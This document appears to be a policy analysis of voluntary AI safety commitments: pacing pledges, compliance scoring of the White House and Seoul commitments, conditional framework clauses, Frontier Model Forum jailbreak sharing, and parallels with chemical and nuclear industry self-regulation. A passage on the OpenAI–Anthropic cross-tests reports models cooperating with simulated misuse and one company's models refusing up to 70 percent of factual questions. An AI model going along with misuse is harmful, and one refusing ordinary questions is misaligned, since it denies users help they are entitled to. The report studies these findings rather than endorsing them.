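The US government was less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei himself wanted to keep the American lead over China, which limits how far even a willing group of American companies could slow down.

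OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published a second essay. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A ceiling on capability doesn't limit speed, so two companies could accept the same ceiling and still race to reach it.

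#### Does a lone pause forfeit the lead?

Rosenbacke and colleagues state the usual objection to pausing alone. A company can slow itself but not its rivals, so it could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. In Gan's model, the world does become somewhat safer, but the company still loses heavily if it holds back far enough. Anthropic provided an example of a less extreme case, a short pause by a company with a comfortable lead.

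*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes steps that Anthropic had taken alone and calls for legislation. The company moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It would use the time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic would extend the delay if its safety work was not ready by January.

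Whenever a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months and the follower keeps its speed, a complete six-week stop would use up half the lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so at least one rival did not appear to be waiting. Amodei had written in October that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

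This supports the objection, but the evidence comes mainly from the company that made the sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* noted that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original start date or the new one. Anthropic also kept selling its existing models and released new versions of two of them in November. Its shares rose on the day of the announcement, but a stock index added the company that day, which forced some funds to buy shares.

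Delaying training to better protect the weights from theft helps the public, but it also protects one of Anthropic's most valuable assets. A company might do that even if it cared nothing about its rivals or the common good. The alignment work is a better example of Olson's large member, especially if Anthropic publishes what it learns.

Other critics thought the sacrifice was far too small. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day wait to a car near a cliff in thick fog slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, when he thinks it should stop. Critics can be right both that a lone pause sacrifices too much and that this one was too short. A company that fears losing its lead will choose a pause short enough to keep it, which may also be too short to make much difference.

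Amodei also wants to stay ahead in order to influence rivals. He argues that they copy a leading company's safety practices, partly because they compete for the same employees, and that the leader has more power to raise their standards. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic's approach leads others to race for capability as well as for safety, and that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei accepts that this would work to some extent. If so, Anthropic would lose only some of its influence by falling behind, and a longer pause would hurt it less than the objection implies.

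## What AI companies did after signing

No agreement obliged Anthropic to delay its training run. But when a company does what a joint pledge requires, outsiders have to work out whether it would have done the same without signing.

### Why a perfect record can mean very little

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom examined this problem for treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes had observed that states keep most of their treaties even though other states rarely punish breaches. They concluded that enforcement matters less than people think, and that most breaches come from unclear wording or a lack of money and skill. Downs and his colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to sign. If they mostly sign treaties that require little, they will keep them without enforcement, and their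 good record won't show whether they would keep one that required more.

On this view, a treaty's depth is what matters, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States usually have more to gain from cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs a heavier penalty to keep them compliant.

Suppose developer A spends 150 expert-days testing each new model, B spends 120 and C spends 90. They could sign an easy pledge, which all three would keep, or a hard one, which only A would keep while B and C went on testing as they did before.

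| Pledge | Signatories that keep it | Extra days of testing |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 days per model | 3 of 3 | 10 |
| At least 200 days per model | 1 of 3 | 50 |

The pledge that every signatory keeps achieves a fifth as much as the one that most signatories break. It still has some value, since C did improve. But seeing how small the improvement was requires knowing what the companies did before signing and, ideally, what they were already planning to do next.

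John Meyer and Brian Rowan described another way compliance can mislead in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organisations create departments, procedures and job titles partly because regulators, investors and the public expect them to. Doing so gives them legitimacy, whether or not it changes their daily work. When these formal structures conflict with the daily work, managers tend to keep the two separate and avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap. Schools, one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, check teachers' qualifications carefully but pay much less attention to what happens in the classroom.

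In Downs's case, the company complies because it was already doing what the agreement requires. In Meyer and Rowan's case, it creates something new, such as a safety committee, but releases the same models on the same dates. This makes an agreement that requires new committees especially hard to judge from outside. A committee set up for show can also become important later, because it gives its members a position from which to object.

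Together, these arguments suggest four checks for telling a binding commitment from a ceremonial one:

- **Demand:** Does the text require more than the company did already or was about to do?
- **Specificity:** Would two people who knew all the facts agree on whether the company had kept its promise?
- **Verification:** Can anyone outside the company find out those facts?
- **Cost:** Does the company lose anything it values if it breaks the promise?

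### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough compliance study so far and covers the oldest of the agreements. It scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The study divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase taken from the text, such as "internal red-teaming" (having staff attack a model to find its weaknesses). A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the phrase required.

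| Company | Signed | In the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 67% each |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 50% each |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 43% |
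| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 37% |
| Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 37% each |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 13% |

The mean score was 53 percent, and no company met all the indicators. The paper lists Adobe's score as 36.7 percent, but its averages are correct only if Adobe scored 50 percent.

Scores also varied by commitment, and some of the high scores were for commitments that required little. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92 percent. However, half of the 16 companies made no models of that kind, and most of those got full marks for that reason. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent. Every company also earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which any seller would want to tell its customers.

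Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft. They averaged 17 percent, and eleven of them, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, scored zero. (The paper gives 22.9 percent elsewhere, but the average can't exceed 20.8 percent if eleven companies score zero and none gets full marks on all three of the commitment's indicators.) Companies averaged 34 percent on bug bounties and other ways for outsiders to report flaws.

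The four indicators on sharing information averaged 53 percent but varied widely. All 16 companies had joined some forum for sharing, because all belonged to a consortium that the US government had set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let its AI Safety Institute examine their models.

#### Did the Forum make its members better?

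The six Forum members took the top six places. They averaged 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. The Forum could have contributed to this, since it publishes technical guidance partly meant to help companies keep such commitments.

A small part of the gap comes from the scoring itself. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for one indicator, on having a forum that shares information about risks, largely because they belonged to the Forum. That indicator is worth 3.3 points, about a tenth of the gap.

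Selection probably explains much more. The Forum admits only frontier developers, and its founders also required applicants to show a strong commitment to safety, so its members would score high even if membership had no effect. They also have more money and staff than Cohere or Stability AI, and they build the kind of model the commitments were written for. A company like Salesforce, which mainly sells business software, has less reason to publish how it guards the weights of a frontier model.

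The date of signing doesn't help to separate these explanations, because all six Forum members signed in the first group. Inflection was the only other company in that group, and it scored 37 percent. But Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, so Inflection makes a poor comparison.

Amazon and Meta help show whether Forum membership raised companies' scores or stronger companies chose to join. Both joined in May 2024, only seven months before the evidence ends, and each scored 67 percent. That is below the four founders' average of 78 percent but far above the average for non-members. Membership would have had to work very quickly to produce most of their lead over non-members, so the better explanation is that strong performers joined. Scores from before May 2024 would be a much better test, but the study doesn't have them.

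#### What the scores leave out

The study measures what companies published, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company may protect its model weights well but have good reason not to describe how, since the details could help attackers. The zero scores for eleven companies therefore show only that they published no evidence of security.

Scores can also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. Public documents also can't establish whether a company follows its written procedures, the gap between procedure and practice that worried Meyer and Rowan.

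The scoring process provides some evidence that the commitments were not specific enough. Two trained researchers, working independently from the same rubric, scored 480 combinations of company and indicator. They initially disagreed on 117 of them, about a quarter, over whether a company had done what it promised. That is far fewer than the roughly 240 disagreements expected if both had given points at random at the same average rate. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

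The study can't show whether the commitments required companies to change what they were doing, because it has no scores from before July 2023. Its proposed remedy is sensible and would take little effort. Six months after signing, companies would report what they had done for each commitment and what they had changed because of it.

### Who kept the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because they came with a deadline. Each signatory had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would set risk limits and what it would do as a model approached them.

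*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which the evaluation group METR last updated in December 2025, lists published frameworks from ten of the original 16 companies.

| When the framework appeared | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit of May 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Between the summit and the end of 2024 | Naver |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft |
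| Draft in February 2025, final version in August | xAI |
| Not on METR's list | IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

METR's list also includes Magic and Nvidia, which signed later. Since January 2026, a California law has required large frontier developers to publish such a framework, so a framework published after that date is weak evidence of whether the Seoul pledge works.

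The three companies in the top row had already done what they were promising to do. Google published its framework only four days before the summit, perhaps with the summit in mind, but Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, so the duty to publish required almost no change from them.

The frameworks published in February 2025 are the best evidence that a multi-developer commitment changed what developers did. Five companies issued a framework for the first time within a few days of the deadline, and xAI issued its draft. European regulators were then drafting rules that would also require such documents, which may explain why the companies were willing to write them but doesn't explain why so many finished in the same week or two.

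xAI published its safety framework late and suffered no obvious loss. Its draft applied only to future models, and the company promised a revised version within three months. In May 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the deadline had passed. In July xAI released its Grok 4 model without a final framework, and that month the US Defense Department awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. xAI published the final framework in August.

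#### A dispute that the text could not settle

Google and the other Seoul signatories had promised to be transparent about how they carried out their commitments and to explain what part outsiders, including governments, played in assessing risk. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental", but did not publish a safety document for it until mid-April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its promises. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

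Both positions are defensible, because the commitments set no deadline for publishing test results after a release. The breach would have been clear if the commitments had required companies to publish on the day of release, or if they had defined "release" to include experimental versions.

#### What the published frameworks contain

Publishing a framework is easier than keeping the rest of the pledge, which is to name an intolerable level of risk and stop if the company can't stay below it. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practice from any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored 52 percent.

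The criteria are strict, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop theirs. But two of the gaps the researchers found almost everywhere concern the core of the Seoul promise. Most companies had not quantified the risk they would tolerate, and most had not specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. A company can therefore have a framework, meet the deadline and appear on METR's list without promising to stop at any identifiable point.

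### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some companies have also written exceptions into their frameworks that apply when a competitor is less careful. The argument for these exceptions is based on marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what already exists. If a rival has released a model that helps people make biological weapons, withholding a similar model costs its developer money and protects almost nobody.

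OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

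In its original policy, Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, though by 2024 a footnote allowed lower safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 went much further. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, the news site Semafor reported. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it no longer made sense to make commitments alone if competitors were racing ahead. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

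Google's framework has a milder version of the same idea. It describes some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if Google alone adopted them.

#### How the leader's conduct decides everyone's duties

Suppose developers A, B and C all adopt Anthropic's condition, and A leads. B and C have no duty to pause because they are behind, and A has one only if its lead is significant. The rule therefore binds at most one company at a time, and none when the leaders are close. Amodei says the leaders are usually close, so whether the rule binds anyone will usually depend on whether a lead of a few months counts as significant.

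The duty can also cancel itself. If A is six months ahead and stops while B keeps going, its lead shrinks by about a month for every month of the pause. If A regards anything under two months as insignificant, its duty ends after four:

longest required pause = current lead − smallest lead that counts as significant

B can extend the pause by slowing down too, but nothing in A's policy gives B a reason to. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower stops racing once it has caught up. These policies include only the leader's side of that bargain.

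OpenAI's clause works differently, because any frontier developer can trigger it by releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards. If every company had the same clause, one such release could loosen all their commitments. A weak developer probably couldn't trigger it, because its model would hardly change the overall risk. So the company with the most capable models has the most influence over how careful the others have to be, and it can use that influence just by lowering its own standards.

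OpenAI's conditions require it to stay more protective than the rival, so it can lower its standards towards the rival's but must keep them higher. It must also announce the change publicly, which gives outsiders something to check. Anthropic's condition is harder to verify, because estimating its lead requires knowing about models that its rivals haven't released.

A conditional promise can keep others cooperating, as the threat to stop cooperating does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only if the response hurts the cheater. If a rival dropped its protections against biological misuse and OpenAI relaxed its own in response, the rival would suffer no more than everyone else. The clause serves a legitimate aim, protecting OpenAI from being at a disadvantage, but it is a poor deterrent.

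These clauses also make the companies' duties depend on each other without making them joint in Gilbert's sense. A rival's carelessness frees a company from its promise even though the rival owed it nothing, and either can change course without the other's consent. The companies take on the main weakness of a joint commitment, that one breach can undo it, but get little of the benefit.

In November, Anthropic delayed its next training run even though it had already weakened its written duty to pause. Weaker written commitments therefore don't always lead to weaker conduct, but the delay was voluntary, so the company is free to end it.

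### What no company could have done alone

Nearly all the steps companies have taken since signing are ones a single company could take alone. The two clearest exceptions are sharing information about threats and testing one another's models.

#### Sharing threats through the Forum

In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to make this kind of exchange easier. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information:

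- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards)
- attempts by outsiders to break into models or manipulate them
- worrying capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at helping to build biological weapons

The members had first tried the idea informally. When Anthropic was about to publish several jailbreaks, and when OpenAI issued reports on misuse, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms. These warnings are useful because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and a developer can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. Lawyers also had to define the exchange narrowly because competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other.

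Eleven months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. They had also used the exchange to produce guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum credited the exchange with helping the firms make their models safer.

This is the most detailed public account of the agreement in use, and it comes from the organisation that runs the exchange. It gives no count of reports, no example of one firm fixing a flaw because another warned it, and no breakdown by member. Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers could use a published jailbreak. Annual totals for each member wouldn't help an attacker, though, and would show whether all six firms contribute or one supplies most of the reports.

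The agreement also permits sharing without requiring it, so a member can receive every warning and send none without breaking a rule. Members are most tempted to withhold information about worrying capabilities, because telling rivals what a new model can do also reveals how far ahead the company is. For the same reason, this information would matter most for pacing, since agreements are hard to sustain when a company's lead is hidden.

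In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguished this information exchange from incident reporting and incident response. Incident reporting normally runs one way, from a company to an authority, after something has gone wrong. Incident response means containing the damage while it happens. The Forum's agreement covers neither, so a member can participate fully without telling any government about an accident.

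Only members could take part in the original exchange. The Forum planned to try it with other frontier companies, which would help because attackers also target models from companies other than the six members. Until then, a developer outside the Forum has to find the same flaws by itself or wait for someone to publish them.

#### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. The tests required cooperation because each company relaxed some of the filters that normally surround its models. A company can often test a rival's public model without asking, but it can't relax the rival's filters itself.

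Each company found weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse, such as requests for help planning an attack, much more readily than its own models did. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, matched or outperformed Anthropic's models in many of the tests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

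Each company had an interest in finding faults in the other, which makes the mild or favourable findings more believable. The comparisons are less reliable, because each company used tests it had developed on its own models and knew less about how to get the best out of its rival's models.

The exercise was limited as a safety measure. All the models were already on sale, so the results couldn't delay a release, and neither company had promised to act on the other's findings. Cooperation was also fragile. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude models over an alleged breach of its commercial terms, though it said access for safety tests would continue.

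The two companies had comparable models to offer each other. A small developer has less to trade, because OpenAI would learn little about the frontier from testing its model. Such voluntary exchanges are therefore likely to happen among the leading companies, while smaller ones depend on governments or paid auditors for outside tests.

### The Accord's first deadlines

None of the Accord's four layers involves one company policing another, even though the text of the four-point plan is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump nevertheless told reporters when he announced the Accord that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

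The administration then set up a task force, which had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, its members met representatives of the signatories and agreed on the first dates with them. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attended in xAI's place. Accounts of the meeting describe some steps in stronger terms than others.

| Step | Date | Verb |
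|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed" |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" |

CNA quoted the words "committed" and "will aim to" from the White House statement, but "agreed" is the reporter's verb for the two December steps. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, a Brazilian account of the same statement, uses the Portuguese for "committed" when describing the auditor, so the difference between "agreed" and "committed" may not mean much.

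A company that said it "will aim to" hold a meeting has not broken its word if it tried and failed, whereas one that committed to a standard by 31 January has broken its word if it doesn't have one. The White House used "will aim to", its weakest verb, for the board review, which is the only one of the four steps in which somebody would ask whether the company had complied.

The dates still improve on the September text, which had none. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting adds heft to the agreement. That seems right as far as specificity goes, because on 1 January a journalist can ask each company whether it has an auditor and get a yes or no answer.

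The content of the steps is much vaguer. By the end of December the companies have to announce how and when they will introduce controls, but they don't have to introduce them. Each company's minimum standards are "internal", so all six could choose different ones. The companies also have to hire auditors before anyone has agreed how to audit these controls. According to Folha de Pernambuco, the signatories stressed that such standards still need developing.

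Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the question of who checks the auditors a giant loophole in the deal. Her company sells accredited AI audits, so she would profit from a rule requiring accreditation. But the loophole does exist, because nothing announced on 3 December prevents a company from hiring a friendly firm, limiting what that firm may see and keeping its findings private.

The December steps probably require less of Anthropic and OpenAI than of xAI or Nvidia. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let in outside evaluators, while xAI was late with its Seoul framework and Nvidia's public documents scored half the available points for the 2023 commitments.

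The companies also agreed to coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco. This could make their six separate efforts more like a joint one, but the Forum's members and the Accord's signatories are not all the same companies. The Forum still had the same six members in June 2026, when its director listed them for a congressional subcommittee in the Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. Unless the membership has changed, SpaceX and Nvidia will have to coordinate through a body in which they have no vote, while Amazon and Microsoft will have votes despite not having signed the Accord.

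The minimum standards and the first board review are due on the same day in January, which also creates a practical problem. If a committee meets just before the deadline, the standards may not be finished, and if it meets that day, it could be reviewing standards that have only just taken effect.

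## What made agreements binding in other industries

It is too early to measure what the White House Accord changed. Other industries have had similar agreements for decades, and researchers have studied what several of them achieved.

Power was unequal in four other industries that made joint agreements, and this inequality helped to enforce some of the agreements and kept others weak. American chemical makers adopted a common safety code in 1989. The companies that run American nuclear power stations began inspecting one another after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Clothing companies that buy from Bangladesh set up two rival safety schemes in 2013. American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

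### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt every chemical company's reputation, because most Americans didn't distinguish one company from another. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

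The industry's main American trade body, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care. All of the association's members, about 180 companies that made most of the industry's output, had to adopt it. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices.

The codes specified what companies had to organise but set no targets for the results. One of them required an "ongoing reduction" in waste and left the amount to each company. King and Lenox pointed out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for persistent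 breaches, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

Large and well-known companies such as Du Pont had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. King and Lenox found that companies were more likely to be members of the programme if they were bigger, better known or made mostly chemicals. These companies resemble Olson's large member, who gains enough from a common good to pay more than its share. But they needed smaller companies to join too, because the public judged the industry as a whole. Competition law also limited the penalties a trade association could impose. That may be why the programme's terms were easy for almost any company to accept.

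#### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They used official reports on 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, to compare each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

Companies that polluted more than similar ones were more likely to join, perhaps because they wanted help or because membership offered some protection if something went wrong. Simply comparing members with non-members is therefore misleading. The programme would look less effective than it was if its members found it unusually hard to clean up, and more effective if they still had cheap improvements to make.

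King and Lenox first dealt with this by comparing companies that started from the same level of relative pollution. Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year on a scale where 1 is a typical gap between similar plants. King and Lenox then controlled for every fixed difference between companies, in effect comparing each company with itself before and after it joined or left. The estimate still showed slower improvement among members, but it was no longer statistically significant.

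They also checked whether companies improved faster after the programme began. The table shows how much each group's yearly rate of improvement changed after 1990, in percentage points, calculated from their estimates.

| What they compared | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | +10.8 | +1.7 |
| Companies, allowing for fixed differences | +11.9 | +1.1 |
| Plants | +13.1 | +5.7 |
| Plants, allowing for fixed differences | +19.3 | +10.7 |

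Non-members' improvement sped up more than members' in every version. King and Lenox concluded that members were improving no faster than before the programme. That fits the company figures but not the plant figures, where members' improvement also sped up, so it is safer to conclude only that members fell behind other companies. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

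Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies over a longer period, from 1988 to 2001. They handled the worry about dirtier companies differently, by looking for what economists call instruments, which here were facts that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant they were studying.

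In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft of the same work, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger gave the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a New Jersey plant, joining Responsible Care costs it less, because it already has to do part of what the code requires. Once Dow joins, its Louisiana plant is in the programme too, but the pressure in New Jersey shouldn't by itself change pollution in Louisiana. So if plants like Louisiana's pollute more than similar plants outside the programme, membership is the likely reason.

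Members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership offset nearly four years of the usual decline.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. In the earlier draft, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, most estimates showed no difference between the groups, and a few showed an increase of 7 to 9 percent. The method also fails if a company under pressure in New Jersey moves its dirtiest production to Louisiana, because the estimated effect of Responsible Care would then wrongly include the resulting rise in pollution there. But neither pair of researchers found any sign that membership reduced pollution on average.

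Membership did appear to reduce accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that it prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. When they instead matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents, or roughly 15 percent from the same baseline. Even the smaller figure implied savings of $180 million a year.

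A company has its own reasons to prevent an explosion, which can destroy its plant and attract news coverage. Slow emissions mostly harm other people, few of whom notice. A voluntary code could therefore help companies prevent accidents, by spreading good practice, but do nothing to reduce emissions.

Members also gained from belonging, whatever they did about pollution. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members received fewer planned inspections from the federal workplace-safety agency, although their overall chance of being inspected was no lower. Unlike other inspections, planned ones aren't triggered by a plant's recent conduct, so the agency seems to have treated membership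 itself as a sign of safety.

#### After outside certification

The association, now the American Chemistry Council, redesigned the programme in 2002. It required independent certification of each member's headquarters and plants and began posting members' performance figures on its website, according to Quality Digest. The certification requirement took effect in 2005.

Researchers have found no sign that third-party certification worked. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members' emissions before and after certification was introduced with those of other chemical plants. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna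 and Vidovic, 2018) found the same for accidents at 1,136 plants.

A likely explanation is that the auditors checked whether a company had a management system, with goals, procedures and regular reviews, but not whether its emissions were below a given level. A plant with a well-run system could pass without reducing its emissions. The Accord's auditors will face the same problem if they only check that each AI developer follows controls it designed for itself.

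The programme's own figures don't show whether it reduced emissions. The American Chemistry Council's *Protecting the Environment* reports that members cut their hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent between 2017 and 2023, or about 1 percent a year, but doesn't compare them with companies outside the programme.

### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Every company that operates an American nuclear power station is a member, and executives from these companies make up its board.

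*Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, describes an industry whose companies depended on one another's safety. After Three Mile Island, a second serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Federal law also requires all the other companies to contribute when an accident's damage exceeds the responsible operator's own insurance, today by more than $150 million per reactor. Even a well-run company therefore had a strong financial interest in how the worst-run one behaved.

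The institute relies mainly on inspection. About every two years, a team spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching operators work and interviewing staff. The team includes engineers on loan from other power companies, who know what a well-run control room looks like and are hard to fool. The institute gives the plant an overall grade and keeps the report confidential.

Chief executives learn the grades at a closed annual meeting. Those with the best plants receive applause, and those with the worst have to face colleagues whose companies they are putting at risk. This works partly because the group is small and the same people meet every year.

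Insurance adds a financial penalty. The power companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considers INPO's grades when setting premiums and expects its customers to belong to the institute. Federal rules require operators to carry property insurance, and few other insurers could provide enough of it, so leaving INPO is hardly practical.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, backs up these arrangements. It licenses reactors and can order an operator to shut one down, which can cost the company far more than a higher insurance premium.

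#### Which of these did the work?

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the best-known test. INPO had criticised its management for years and had pressed the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to improve. The company promised changes but made too few of them. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on shift and ordered the plant to shut down.

The institute became much more effective after that. In early 1988 its president sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. The plant didn't restart until 1989.

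Peer inspectors found the problem early, but their criticism and embarrassment in front of other executives were not enough to fix it. An order from the NRC, which Rees described as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", forced the company to act, and INPO's detailed knowledge then helped determine what had to change. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC went on to order a shutdown.

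Peer pressure was probably the main reason that companies willing to improve did so, while the NRC mattered most for the few that weren't willing. Most plants never came close to a forced shutdown, and the NRC alone couldn't have supplied as many experienced operators as the industry lent to the inspection teams.

It is harder to say how much insurance contributed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that insurance normally makes people less careful, because somebody else will pay for the damage. An insurer reduces harm only if monitoring its customers or charging careless ones more outweighs that effect. The nuclear insurer can do both cheaply because INPO does the inspecting, but premiums didn't get Peach Bottom to reform either.

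Trout recommends a similar arrangement for AI, in which a specialised insurer, ideally owned by its customers, would cover a few major developers against catastrophes. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the idea. He expects such an insurer won't appear unless governments require developers to buy cover.

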